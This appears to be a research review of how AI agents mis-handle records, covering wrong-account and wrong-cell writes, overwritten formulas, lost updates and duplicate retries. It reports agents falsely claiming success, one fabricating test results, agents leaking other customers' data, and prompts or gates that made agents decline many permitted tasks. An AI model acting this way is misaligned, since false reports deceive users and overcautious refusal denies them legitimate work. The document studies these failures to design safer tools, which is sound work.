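When the second customer came before the requester in the data, the lookup returned the wrong person. Agents then changed that customer's records or used their payment method in 23.2% of conversations. The rate was 25.8% when the simulated user could also give their own street address if asked. In most of these cases, the agent never questioned whether it had the right account. Agents also revealed the second customer's private details, such as an email address or order number, in about 92% of conversations. They completed 10 to 12% of the tasks, compared with about 65% when only one customer matched.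 When the second customer came after the requester, no agent changed the wrong account.

The wrong account contained none of the orders the user was asking about, so the agents had evidence of the mistake. Two customers with similar orders might be even easier to confuse. However, few of the lookup tools in the researchers' audit return only the first match, so these rates apply to an uncommon case in which two customers share a name and the tool returns only one of them.

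Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each handled 40 of the tasks and together made 18 wrong-account writes in 80 conversations. A note in the lookup result that other users might match reduced the number only to 14. In the single-request tests, the same kind of note had stopped these models in most runs. The user's replies may explain the difference. Of the 32 wrong-account writes with and without the note, 14 came after the agent had questioned the account, and none of these followed an answer that identified it. Ten followed a reply that fitted either customer, and four followed an instruction to continue with an account that the agent had described as verified.

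The researchers then compared the original lookup with three alternatives. The complete lookup returned every matching account, and the masked lookup did the same but partly hid the street address. The street check returned no account until the agent supplied a street address that matched exactly one account. The table shows results for the 13 earlier agents with a user who knew their address, averaged over both positions of the second customer.

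| Lookup | Wrong account changed (%) | Private details revealed (%) | Other customer's street named (%) | Task completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.9 | 46.0 | 14.2 | 38.4 |
| Complete | 4.2 | 30.1 | 11.1 | 54.9 |
| Masked | 0.9 | 7.6 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| Street check | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.5 |

Listing both accounts reduced wrong writes but gave agents access to the other customer's data, which they often repeated to the user. Masking mostly prevented this, but it hid only the house number, so agents still revealed the other customer's street name when they asked the user to choose between the two addresses.

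The zeros for the street check follow from its design, since the tool never returns the other account to a truthful user. The more informative result is the completion rate, which was 66.0%, the same as when only one customer matched. The researchers didn't test users who lied about the address or had forgotten it. Anyone who knows a customer's address could pass the check, so a real service would need proper authentication as well.

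A connector for the Orders sheet could work the same way, rejecting changes to either of J. Patel's orders until the agent supplied an order number from the user. This would protect the record even if the agent would otherwise have guessed.

### Wrong records in ordinary office tasks

Both sets of tests deliberately included records that were easy to confuse. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) covers a broader range of failures. Its benchmark has 420 tasks, written in Chinese and set in a simulated company, across seven business functions, including finance, human resources and procurement. It checks both the agent's answer and the final state of the database.

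They examined the 101 tasks failed by the top-ranked combination on their leaderboard, the model Kimi K3 running in the DeepAgents harness. Of the database-side failures, 60% fell into a category that covers both writing to the wrong record and entering the wrong value. In another 28%, the agent never made the required write, and 11% involved redundant or duplicate writes. An agent that misses the existing record can create a duplicate, for example by adding a new paid order for J. Patel and leaving order 1044 open.

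The 60% category combines two different errors, so wrong-record writes could make up any share of the database failures up to 60%. Liu and colleagues summarise the category as cases in which the agent finds the object "but writes the wrong content", which describes a wrong value in the right record. Only 101 of the 420 tasks failed, so the whole category covers at most about 14% of tasks.

The analysis of the agent's answers gives a clearer sign that record selection is a problem. Wrong values or entities made up 25% of the causes of error, and extra and missing items made up 24% each. Liu and colleagues describe the typical mistake as choosing the wrong one of two similarly named records, or searching with a slightly wrong filter. They don't count confusion between similar names separately.

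### What it costs to ask

One objection to these safeguards is that an agent that keeps asking questions saves its user little work, and the results for the confidence gate support it. In 300 runs with direct calls, agents completed 222 tasks correctly and changed the wrong record in the other 78. With the gate, they made no wrong-record errors but completed only 95 tasks, 127 fewer than with direct calls, and declined the other 205. Only 25 of the declined runs involved a truly ambiguous request.

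Babu and Indukuri report that the gate never asked for clarification unnecessarily, but they counted a question as unnecessary only if the request had a single plausible candidate from the start. This measure leaves out tasks with several candidates where the available information pointed to the right one. Agents that had to act handled many of those tasks correctly.

General instructions to be careful can have the same drawback. Zhao and colleagues added a prompt telling agents to ask whenever several records matched or a record contradicted the user. With a counted second match, the 36 earlier agents acted in 9% of runs on average, down from 54% without the prompt. But the prompt also left 16 of them acting in no more than a quarter of runs when only one record matched. Only seven kept acting on clear requests while holding back on ambiguous ones. A few agents were too hesitant even without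 such a prompt. Mistral Large 3, for example, acted on only 8% of requests that had a single match.

Task completion fell most when the agent had no way to tell the two situations apart. In the retail test, the researchers combined the note about other possible matches with a policy that such a match did not verify the user's identity. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then made no wrong-account writes, but only because they stopped writing at all. In tasks with just one matching customer, their combined completions fell from 67 of 80 to 2.

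Asking is much less of a burden when the tools show whether a question is needed. In the single-request tests, the three newest models acted on 96 to 100% of requests with one match and on none with two listed or counted matches. The objection therefore applies mainly to agents that ask without looking first, and to tools that prevent them from looking. On the Orders sheet, an agent can read the customer column with one tool call, without interrupting the user, and find that Ana Ruiz has one order and J. Patel has two, so only the request about J. Patel needs a question.

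Some uncertainty will remain when the tools are limited, and Zhao and colleagues' rule is demanding in those cases because it requires the agent to look or ask however unlikely a second match is. If one customer in fifty has a second order and the search always hides it, the agent would ask 49 unnecessary questions for each necessary one. Asking so often could be worthwhile before deleting records or sending payments, but excessive for a draft that the user will read anyway. Babu and Indukuri make a similar distinction by giving each type of action a risk level, from low for reading a document to critical for deleting or cancelling something.

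When the user can reverse a change, the agent has an easier option under the rule, which is to act and then disclose the doubt. The earlier agents rarely did this. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 of them a reversible action, those that had previously held back acted more often, but reversibility by itself did not make the agents more open about their assumptions. Of the 12 that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 mentioned the other match in at most half of those runs.

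The user also has to be able to answer the agent's question. In the retail test with the complete lookup, the 13 earlier agents made 67 wrong-account writes after questioning the account, and 64 of these followed a reply from the user. The simulated user didn't know their own email address and often picked one that the agent had listed. The newest models avoided wrong-account writes with this lookup but often got stuck asking for an email address the user couldn't provide.

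Neither study tested questions on real people, so how much interruption users would tolerate is unknown. For J. Patel's orders, "Do you mean order 1042 for 80 or order 1044 for 150?" gives the user two details they are likely to recognise. Asking for an internal row number would be useless, and "Are you sure?" would not distinguish the two records.

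## Right record, wrong cell

If the connector accepts only cell addresses, an agent that has correctly identified order 1044 can still write to the wrong cell. It can get the address wrong, or the sheet can change before the write arrives.

### Why D5 is not order 1044

D5 refers to a position on the sheet, not to a particular order, so an agent trying to mark order 1044 as paid can mark other records instead. The table shows where the agent can write "paid".

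| Situation | Cell written | Order marked as paid |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes and the agent counts correctly | D5 | 1044, J. Patel |
| A colleague inserts a row above row 2 | D5 | 1043, Lee Wong |
| A colleague sorts by amount, largest first | D5 | 1042, J. Patel |
| The agent counts rows in a list filtered to J. Patel | D3 | 1042, J. Patel |
| The agent counts orders from 1 and forgets the header | D4 | 1043, Lee Wong |
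| The agent counts orders from 0 and forgets the header | D3 | 1042, J. Patel |
| The agent names the wrong tab | D5 on that tab | None, or a record on that tab |

The damage from the sort is harder to spot than the damage from the insertion. The sort puts Lee Wong's order in row 2, order 1044 in row 3, Ana Ruiz's order in row 4 and order 1042 in row 5. The agent then marks J. Patel's other order as paid, and a user who glances at the sheet sees "paid" beside the expected name.

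A filter hides rows without renumbering them. With a filter for J. Patel, the sheet displays rows 3 and 5. An agent that receives those two orders as a list without row numbers could mistake the second order in the list for the second order on the sheet and write to D3 instead of D5. Filters can also mislead an agent that is only reading. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a benchmark of questions about workbooks, includes a rent workbook in which a filter hides one of the tenancies the answer must list. The model Muse Spark 1.3 left out that tenancy and two others.

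Counting errors arise because programs number rows differently. Order 1044 is in row 5 of the sheet, but it is the fourth order, and a program that counts from 0 and skips the header numbers it 3. Microsoft's programming interface for Excel numbers table rows from 0 in this way. An agent that gets a 3 from one tool and passes it to another as a sheet row writes to D3 instead of D5.

Every tab in a workbook has its own cell D5. If an address has no tab name, Google's Sheets API applies it to the first visible tab, so the same request can go to a different tab after someone rearranges them.

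The spreadsheet doesn't update an address that the agent has already worked out, and it updates its own formulas after only some of these changes. *Kale* (Coblenz, Yim and colleagues, 2026) describes how formulas in Excel and Google Sheets follow their data when someone inserts a row, but keep pointing at the old position when someone sorts. A formula elsewhere that looks up order 1044's status in D5 would show order 1042's status after the sort. Naming the cell doesn't help, because in both programs a name follows a cell through cut and paste but not through a sort.

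Even the adjustment for an inserted row can surprise people. If a colleague adds an order for 90 above row 2, the total's formula changes from `=SUM(C2:C6)` to `=SUM(C3:C7)`. The new order is in C2, outside the range, so the total stays at 610 when it should be 700. Coblenz and colleagues asked five graduate students to predict what happens when someone inserts a row directly above a summed range, and none got it right. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a colleague who rearranges a sheet may not know what else has moved.

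### Updating a range and appending a row

Google's Sheets API has separate requests for changing existing cells and adding rows. An update request supplies a range and new values, which replace whatever the range contains. The response gives the range and the number of cells changed. If the agent wrote to D4 by mistake, the response shows that one cell changed, in D4, but not that the row belongs to Lee Wong.

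The request also specifies whether the application interprets each value as if a person had typed it or stores it exactly as sent. If the application stores values as sent, `=SUM(C2:C6)` appears in the cell as text instead of calculating a sum.

When an agent sends an append request, the application chooses the row. The caller supplies a range to search, and the application looks there for a block of data that it treats as a table, then writes the new row underneath. On the Orders sheet, the total in C7 is directly below the data, so the application would probably treat row 7 as the last row of the table. A new order for 90 would then go into row 8, beneath the total, and C7 would still add up only the first five orders. The response includes the range of the table that the application found and the range it wrote to. If the connector passes these on, the agent can see that the table ended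 at row 7.

Appending can also destroy data. By default, Google's append request writes over anything in the cells it reaches. If the sheet had a note in row 9, appending two orders could overwrite the note with the second order. The caller can ask for new rows instead, which pushes the existing content down.

If someone has converted the data into a formal Excel table, the application doesn't have to infer where the data ends, and the table can keep its total in a separate row. Microsoft's API can add a row to a named table, by default at the end, and it returns the new row's position and values. Without a formal table, the caller has to work out the range.

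In the forum thread *AI Agent using google sheets tool*, one user of n8n, a workflow automation tool, describes an agent that prepared invoices and added them to a Google Sheet. The agent called the append tool four times, each time with a different subscription. Each call returned its own values, but all four wrote to the same row, so only the last subscription remained. The agent's closing message listed all four as prepared.

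A reply in the thread attributes the problem to the agent calling the tool several times in parallel, which the tool couldn't yet handle. Each call probably looked for the next empty row before any other call had filled it. If two such calls each added an order to the Orders sheet, both would find row 8 empty, and one order would replace the other. The user fixed the problem by having the agent produce a structured list, then having an ordinary workflow step write the rows. This is one report about one version of one product, so it doesn't show how often agents lose rows.

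### When two parties edit at once

An agent can also interfere with a person's edits, as the n8n calls did with each other. Suppose the agent reads order 1044 as "open". While it works, J. Patel cancels, and a colleague changes D5 to "cancelled". The agent then writes "paid" to D5, overwriting the colleague's change. Programmers call this a lost update, and it can happen even when no row has moved and the address is correct.

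The agent does more damage if it writes more cells than it needs to. Some agents change one value by reading a whole row, editing it and writing the whole row back. If an agent updates the status in D5 this way, and a colleague corrects the amount in C5 from 150 to 170 between the read and the write, the agent changes the amount back to 150. Writing only D5 would have kept the correction. An agent that downloads the workbook, edits the copy and replaces the original with it can undo every change that anyone made in between.

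The application reports success in all of these cases because an ordinary update request doesn't include what the agent expected to find. The cell's earlier value may still be in the version history, but someone would have to suspect a problem to look there.

### Replacing a formula with its result

A write can also put the right number in the right cell and still break the sheet. If the formula in C7 gives 610 and an agent replaces it with the number 610, the display doesn't change. When Mia Cole's order later rises from 60 to 90, the total should become 640, but C7 stays at 610. A user who checks the sheet right after the write sees no sign of the problem, and the error may appear weeks later.

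An agent can do this without intending to change the total. Google's Sheets API returns displayed values unless the caller asks for formulas, so the agent receives 610 for C7 instead of the formula. If it then edits a status and writes the whole block A2:D7 back, it replaces the formula in C7 with the constant 610.

*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) reports a probable case of an agent overwriting a formula. Its benchmark, OfficeEditBench, tests agents on editing existing spreadsheets, slides and documents. In one task, an agent called WorkBuddy produced a workbook with correct current values that passed the checks on its numbers and chart. The workbook failed the checks for an editable formula and for whether the result updated when the source data changed. The person who ran WorkBuddy attributed these failures to the agent replacing an AVERAGE formula with a constant. The logs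 show the failed checks but not the replacement itself.

Agents also leave out formulas when they build a workbook from scratch. In *MBABench*, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) gave agents financial modelling tasks and had experts inspect the results. The Excel versions of Claude and ChatGPT, as well as ChatGPT Pro, tended to enter fixed values where professionals would expect formulas. The values were usually right, which suggests that the agents had calculated them elsewhere and pasted them in. In a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, the web version of Claude filled the output columns with fixed values, and a check that compared only the numbers would have passed the workbook.

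Yen and colleagues don't report how often agents write constants instead of formulas. Some of the cases they observed were in new workbooks, which had no existing formulas to overwrite, so the finding shows that agents tend to write constants, but not how often they overwrite existing formulas.

Some agents write constants instead of formulas because their instructions tell them to. *SkillSpec* (2026) describes a method for revising "skills", written guidance that an agent follows for a type of task. One revised spreadsheet skill tells the agent to write the computed value even when the user asks for a formula, except in tasks about the formula's text. The rule exists because code can put a formula into a file without calculating it, and a program that reads the file without a spreadsheet engine then treats the cell as blank. Writing the computed value avoids this, but the user who asked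 for a formula gets a number that doesn't update when the data changes. Recalculating the workbook in a spreadsheet program before saving would store both the formula and its value.

Constants are also hard to remove later. In one group of tasks in the benchmark SpreadsheetBench 2, agents must repair workbooks where someone has typed numbers instead of references to other cells. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6, got an average of 39.5% of the affected cells right.

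### What spreadsheet benchmarks measure

Several recent benchmarks test agents on spreadsheets, but none of them gives a rate for wrong-cell writes. Scoring is part of the difficulty. If only D5 is checked, an agent that writes "paid" to D4 instead of D5 gets the same score as one that writes "piad" to D5, because D5 is wrong in both cases.

SpreadsheetBench 2 contains 321 business tasks, with an average of 11.8 tabs per workbook and 593.5 cells to change. It scores each workbook in two ways. The first score is the share of target cells with the right value. The second gives credit only if every cell in the workbook matches the reference, including cells the agent should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.6's two scores differ widely.

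| Task | Target cells correct (%) | Whole workbook correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a template | 92.0 | 52.6 |
| Financial modelling | 89.7 | 34.0 |
| Finding and fixing errors | 50.4 | 12.0 |

Across all tasks, including charts, Opus 4.6 scored 34.9%, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 26.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 23.7%. Zhu and colleagues told the agents not to change cells that already held values unless the task required it.

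The gap between the columns doesn't measure misplaced edits, because other errors also widen it. An agent that marks both order 1044 and Lee Wong's order as paid gets its one target cell right but fails on the whole workbook. An agent asked to change 500 cells also fails on the whole workbook if it gets 499 right and one wrong, even if it changes nothing else.

Zhu and colleagues also used Claude Code to analyse the logs and sort Opus 4.6's failures by cause. The two most common causes were inspecting the workbook too little before editing and "wrong target selection", in which the agent knows what to do but does it to the wrong cells or tab. This result is the closest thing to evidence that wrong-cell writes are a major problem in large workbooks.

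The category is broader than its definition, though. Zhu and colleagues' example concerns the debt-to-equity ratio in a financial model of Procter & Gamble. The agent put its formula in the right cells, but the formula read from the wrong ones and added short-term borrowing to the debt, so one result came out at 0.4591 instead of 0.2265. An unknown part of the category therefore consists of faulty references.

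Another example shows the reverse problem, in which a damaging write is attributed to a different cause. The agent was asked to correct inconsistent font colours, but in cell C90 it changed the value from -0.3 to 0.3 and didn't correct the colour. Zhu and colleagues classify this as a misunderstanding of the task. In a third case, the agent filled in empty cells and broke existing formulas that depended on those cells being zero.

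Of the benchmarks, OfficeEditBench most clearly separates missing changes from unwanted ones. For each task, it specifies what must change and what must stay the same, and checks the two separately. Wu and Wu ran 170 tasks on three products, WorkBuddy, Doubao and Codex, with results fixed in September 2026. In the 50 easy tasks, Codex made every requested change, but eight of its workbooks failed because a hidden tab named "Lists" had become visible.

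No product fully passed any of the 50 hard tasks, each of which involves a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document. Among outputs with three usable files, WorkBuddy failed checks on parts of the spreadsheet that should have stayed the same in 33 of 46 cases, Doubao in 44 of 50 and Codex in 35 of 49.

These counts don't measure how serious the changes were, because a single changed cell fails a check just as a ruined table does. Wu and Wu haven't compared the automatic verdicts with human judgement, and they found some doubtful ones. In one task, the checker flagged an added row as an unwanted change even though the user had asked the agent to list the cancelled flights in it. The checks also don't distinguish a value put in the wrong cell, such as a misplaced "paid", from other unwanted changes, such as an unhidden tab.

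Benchmarks with newer models reveal less about placement. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) gave agents 101 tasks that each required building a complete financial model from the inputs. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, passed 16% of them. On tasks of medium difficulty or harder, no agent got all the numbers right more than 59% of the time.

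Poeltl and colleagues traced the wrong numbers to five causes: misread instructions (44%), poor professional judgement (28%), technical or delivery failures (15%), errors in building the model (11%) and missing sense checks (2%). A value in the wrong cell would most naturally count as a building error. Building and delivery errors together made up 13% of the failures of the Claude and GPT agents, compared with 47% for the other agents. Stronger models may therefore seldom lose track of cells in a workbook they laid out themselves, but this is little evidence of how they would handle a sheet that someone else designed and other people are still editing.

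*GDP.xlsx* grades only text answers about a workbook, so its results are evidence about the reading that comes before a write, not about the write itself. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of attempts.

Nobody has therefore measured how often agents write to the wrong cell. The benchmarks that involve editing also give the agent its own copy of a file, which nobody else changes during the task. They don't test how the agent handles the insertions, sorts and lost updates that can happen in a shared sheet, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent is safe there.

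### Writing to the record instead of the position

A connector can remove much of the risk by accepting a key instead of an address. A call to such a tool might contain the following:

```json
{
  "name": "update_order",
  "arguments": {
    "order_number": 1044,
    "expected": { "customer": "J. Patel", "amount": 150, "status": "open" },
    "set": { "status": "paid" }
  }
}
```

When the call arrives, the connector searches the "Order number" column for 1044, finds the "Status" column by its heading, and writes to the cell in that row and column. This works even if the order has moved since the agent read the sheet or someone has inserted a column. The agent no longer has to count rows, so it can't miscount because of the header or the numbering convention.

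The connector has to look up the row at the moment it writes. If the agent uses the result two minutes later, the address can be out of date again. This matters most when a user has to approve the write, because the sheet can change while they read the preview.

The key also has to identify exactly one row. If a colleague has copied the row for order 1044, the connector will find two matches and should refuse to write. If the sheet stores the order number as text and the connector searches for a number, it may find no match and should again refuse. A tool that adds a new row whenever it finds no match would create a second order 1044 and leave the original open.

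The sheet can still change in the short time between the lookup and the write. A conditional write guards against this by going through only if the record still holds the values the caller expects. HTTP supports conditional writes for applications that choose to use them. The application attaches a version tag to each record, the caller returns the tag with its change, and the application rejects the change with status code 412 if the record has a newer version. The application does the comparison and the write as one step, so no other edit can happen between them.

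Google's request for updating a range has no argument for an expected value, so a Google Sheets connector has to read the row, compare it with the expected value, and then send the write. This leaves a gap of perhaps a fraction of a second between the read and the write. That is much better than relying on an address that is minutes old, but it isn't a guarantee. The connector can also queue its own writes, which would have prevented the lost rows in the n8n report, but a queue doesn't stop a colleague from typing in the sheet.

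The choice of which values the connector compares matters as much as the timing of the check. Suppose the connector still writes to D5, but first checks that the cell contains "open". All five orders on the sheet are open, so the check passes after either the insertion or the sort, and the connector marks the wrong order as paid. Also checking the customer's name catches the insertion, because row 5 now contains Lee Wong's order. It doesn't catch the sort, which puts J. Patel's other order in row 5. To catch both changes, the connector must check the order number or a detail that differs between the two orders, such as the amount.

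Comparing more values can also block writes to the right target. If a colleague corrects the amount of order 1044 from 150 to 155, the call above fails. For a payment, that is probably desirable, since the user may have agreed to a different amount. If the colleague had only fixed a spelling mistake in the customer's name, the refusal would be a nuisance. In either case, the agent should read the record again before it retries, because the same call would fail again, and dropping the condition would remove the check.

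The same kind of check can protect formulas. Before a write, the connector can read the cell's formula from the application and block any attempt to replace it with a constant unless the call explicitly allows it. Locking C7 in the spreadsheet is less reliable because, in Google Sheets, a file's owner can still edit its protected cells, and so can an agent that works through the owner's account.

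Databases and customer-record systems generally give every record a permanent identifier, and update requests use it to specify the record. Ordinary spreadsheets don't, so a column such as "Order number" has to serve instead, and a sheet without one is hard to edit safely. A connector's developer can add a column of unique codes, but colleagues may delete it or duplicate a code by copying a row. Google Sheets also lets software attach hidden labels to rows. These stay with a row when someone inserts another above it, but sorting moves the contents of cells between rows and could leave the labels behind.

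Kale, a prototype spreadsheet by Coblenz and colleagues, has a built-in unique identifier for each row. Formulas that refer to a fixed row use this identifier internally, so they still find the same data after an insertion, a deletion or a sort. In a study with 25 participants, people who restructured documents in Google Sheets often introduced hidden errors, and people using Kale completed the tasks correctly more often. Kale allows references only to single cells, whole rows and whole columns, not to arbitrary blocks such as C2:C6, although the researchers still converted all 60 existing spreadsheets they tried. They tested people, not agents, but an agent's stored address fails for the same reason as a formula's reference.

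An identifier protects only against errors in locating the chosen record on the sheet. If the agent chose order 1042 by mistake, all of these checks will still pass.

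## Claims of success for writes that did not happen

An agent can tell the user that order 1044 is paid when cell D5 still contains "open" and nothing else on the sheet has changed. Unlike a write to the wrong cell, this failure leaves no stray edit that someone might notice, and the user has no reason to try again.

### What can lie behind an unchanged cell

After such a run, D5 may be unchanged for any of four reasons:

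- The agent never made the call. It read the sheet, settled on D5 and reported the change without issuing a write.
- The call failed and the agent claimed success anyway, for example after the application refused the edit with a 403.
- The application answered "success" but changed nothing. A connector might search a column of numbers for the text "1044", find no match, update zero rows and return "OK".
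- The run ended without any statement of the outcome, perhaps because the agent reached a limit on its number of steps.

A run counts as a false success only if the agent claims that the task is done, so a run that ends without a statement doesn't count. An agent that relays a connector's mistaken "OK" makes a false claim but doesn't fabricate it, because a tool result supported it. In an honest failure, the agent says that it couldn't make the change or doesn't know whether it did. A user who is told that an order is still open, for example, can fix it in seconds.

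*HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent errors that involve no attacker, has a category for false reports. In one example, an upload tool reports three successes and two failures, and the agent tells the user that all five files are uploaded. The labelling rules treat the action and the report as separate steps. An agent with read-only access makes one error if it tries to edit a title, and a second if it then receives a permission error but says the title has changed.

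Users also complain that agents claim to have taken actions they never took. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, classifies 679 cases (10.3%) as agents misstating what they had done. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it said it had. The percentage is a share of reported failures, not of all runs, and people are more likely to post about a failure than about a routine success.

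The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea found that agents' claims sometimes did not match their actions in simulated office work, but they do not report how often. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that, while handling a refund, told the customer that a supervisor would be in touch within one business day, then asked the customer for the supervisor's email address.

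Agents may also finish part of a job and report that they finished all of it. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 of the false claims (69.3%) overstated success, and the largest group of these, 110 claims, concerned unfinished requirements. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to a different branch from the one the user's request was tracking.

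### How often agents claim success falsely

Advani counted false successes in 9,876 tau2-bench runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed 1,730 of these runs. The table groups the failures by what the agent told the customer at the end. The last column, calculated from the others, gives false successes as a share of all runs.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success (% of failures) | Honest failure (% of failures) | Unclear (% of failures) | False success (% of all runs) |
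|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45 | 38 | 17 | 10 |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47 | 28 | 24 | 10 |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3 | 79 | 18 | 0.4 |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36 | 44 | 21 | 6 |

Nearly half of the airline and retail failures were false successes, but that amounts to about one run in ten.

Advani labelled the failures by searching each closing message for two sets of phrases. One set signals completion, such as "successfully" or "you're all set", and the other signals failure or a handover, such as "I cannot" or "shall I proceed". Advani labelled a failed run a false success if its message contained only completion phrases, and unclear if it contained phrases from both sets or neither. A manual review of 200 labelled runs matched the phrase search in 91.5% of cases.

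The phrases show that the agent claimed success in a failed run, but not what went wrong. The percentages therefore include wrong-record writes and half-finished jobs as well as writes that never happened. For example, a run would count if the agent marked order 1042 as paid instead of 1044 and then said the order "has been updated".

False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, between 30% and 35% of each Claude model's, and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The Qwen model's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had. The rate may be low in the telecom domain because the simulated customer there can check the state of the system independently. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only such domain, contains 15 false successes, and differs from the other domains in further ways.

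AppWorld agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, so Advani could read their claims directly instead of interpreting closing messages. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" when they finished, so Advani excluded them. The other two recorded a status in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of these (75.8%) it was "success".

This percentage is also a share of failed runs only. Across both designs, about 41% of all 3,510 runs ended in a false success. Agents wrote "success" 2,014 times, and most of those claims were false. However, the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which are several generations old and failed most of these tasks, so the result is weak evidence about current products.

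In AppWorld, the call sequences that best predicted a false claim of success were repeated reads followed by the final report, with no call that changed data. This pattern is more consistent with the agent never attempting the write than with the write failing.

### A test with no honest failures

In a smaller test, an independent developer ran a browser agent 160 times and found no run in which the agent failed and reported the failure. The test covered four tasks and two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, with 20 runs for each combination. After each run, a program checked the page against a success condition that the developer had set in advance and hidden from the agent.

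| Task | Mistral Small: false successes in 20 runs | gpt-oss-120b: false successes in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Log in | 0 | 0 |
| Bring a page to a set number of elements | 18 | 20 |
| Operate controls that change | 20 | 19 |
| Delete all elements but one | 12 | 2 |

Checking the page independently of the agent's claim is a sound design, but 160 is the wrong denominator, because an agent can admit a failure only in a run that fails. Neither model failed the login task. By the developer's counts, 91 runs ended in a false success and 5 reached the step limit without a conclusion, so the finding rests on 96 unsuccessful runs of three tasks. Most of the false successes came from four combinations of task and model that failed at least 18 times out of 20. An agent that misreads a task the same way each time would produce this pattern, so the 91 cases can't be treated as independent evidence.

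When the developer deliberately ended the login session halfway through, Mistral Small detected the login page and reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. Nobody else has repeated the test, and the developer had to correct several measurement errors. The results suggest that an agent may report an obvious interruption and still miss a subtler failure, but they don't show how often this happens with agents in general.

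*Antigravity bug* (2026) is one user's account of a more elaborate false claim of success. Antigravity, Google's coding tool, displayed changes to seven files, two of them new. The user clicked "Accept all", and the agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, reported that the work was complete and had passed its tests. The user then searched the disk and found neither of the new files.

The cause is unknown. When the user asked why this had happened, the agent replied that its tools had returned "Created file" while the changes were still proposals, and that it had made up the test results. If this is true, the case combines a misleading success response with a fabrication. But the agent's earlier reports had just proved false, and nothing in the user's account independently confirms its explanation. The account is also inconsistent, because the user says that none of the claimed changes existed but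 later accepts that one file contained part of the work.

### Runs that end without an outcome

Advani's AppWorld percentages leave out runs in which the agent wrote no status, which made up 3,120 of the 8,190 runs (38%) across all four designs. Advani reasonably treats these as incomplete work rather than false claims. But an agent that stops after issuing some of its writes may leave the sheet partly updated, with no message to tell the user which parts changed.

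In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested whether agents report where a task stands. They added an instruction to tau2-bench requiring agents to end every message to the customer with one of four tags, from "still gathering information" to "completed". Of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks, seven gave a tag at least 93% of the times one was due, and the other four did so at most 10% of the time.

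A report can also go missing because software can't read it. GPT-6 Astra put its tags inside a wrapper that the researchers' strict parser rejected, so it scored zero at every stage. After they removed the wrapper, its tags were correct at every mid-task checkpoint, but at only 48.1% of checkpoints after the task ended. All of its errors at that point named an earlier stage. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern. These newer models sometimes described finished work as unfinished. This is the opposite of a false success, and it could prompt a user to repeat a write that had already succeeded.

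In a separate test with eight models, Wang and colleagues let the agent's own tag determine when a run stopped. In that setup, missing tags ended far more runs (22.7%) than premature claims of completion did (1.6%).

### When the agent cannot know whether the write happened

Sometimes even a careful agent can't tell whether a write went through. Suppose the user asks it to add order 1046, for 90, to the Orders sheet. The agent sends the request, and the connection times out. The request may have been lost on the way, or the application may have added the row but its response was lost. Or the request may still be waiting to be processed, and the row will be added a minute later. The agent sees the same timeout in each case.

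If the agent retries after the first request went through, the sheet will have two rows for order 1046, and a total that covers both would show 790 instead of 700. If the agent gives up after the first request was lost, the order will be missing.

Agents can avoid duplicates by reading the sheet before retrying, which works well when the application has already finished. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in a simulation of six services, including billing, email and a database, over 25,930 runs. Li instructed the agents to perform every action exactly once. When the application had made the change and only the response was lost, the strongest models created a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first, while weaker models created one in 18%.

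Checking the data before retrying fails to prevent duplicates when the original request is still in transit. The agent finds no new record and sends the request again, and then the original arrives too. The same strong models created duplicates in 56% of these runs. The rate was 74% in runs where the network delivered a single request twice, but there the agent receives an ordinary success response, with no sign of a problem.

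Li proves that no amount of checking fully solves the problem of late requests. Suppose a request times out at t₀ and then either never runs or runs at t₀ + δ. Let λ be the time a new record takes to appear in a read. An agent that always completes the task when the request was lost must send it again within some time T. If δ > T + λ, every read before the agent resends returns the same result in both cases, so the agent resends in both, and in the second case the application adds the record twice.

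Waiting helps only if the application guarantees a maximum delay, Δ. The agent can then wait until t₀ + Δ + λ and read once. Few services publish such a limit. When Li drew the delays from a range of 40 seconds to two hours, waiting even an hour per run prevented fewer duplicates than labeling the request.

### How an idempotency key prevents a second row

An idempotency key is a label that identifies one intended action, however many times the request for it arrives. The caller creates the label, such as `add-1046-7f3a`, before the first attempt and sends it with every attempt. The application stores the label with the result. When a second request with the same label arrives, the application returns the stored result without repeating the action. It does the same if the original request is delayed and arrives after the retry.

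The next table shows how many rows the sheet ends up with for order 1046, following the scoring rules that *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) uses for similar tasks.

| What happened to the first request | No retry | Retry with the same key | Retry with a different key |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed and will never run | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It is still running and will finish later | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| It ran, but a read doesn't show the row yet | 1 | 1 | 2 |

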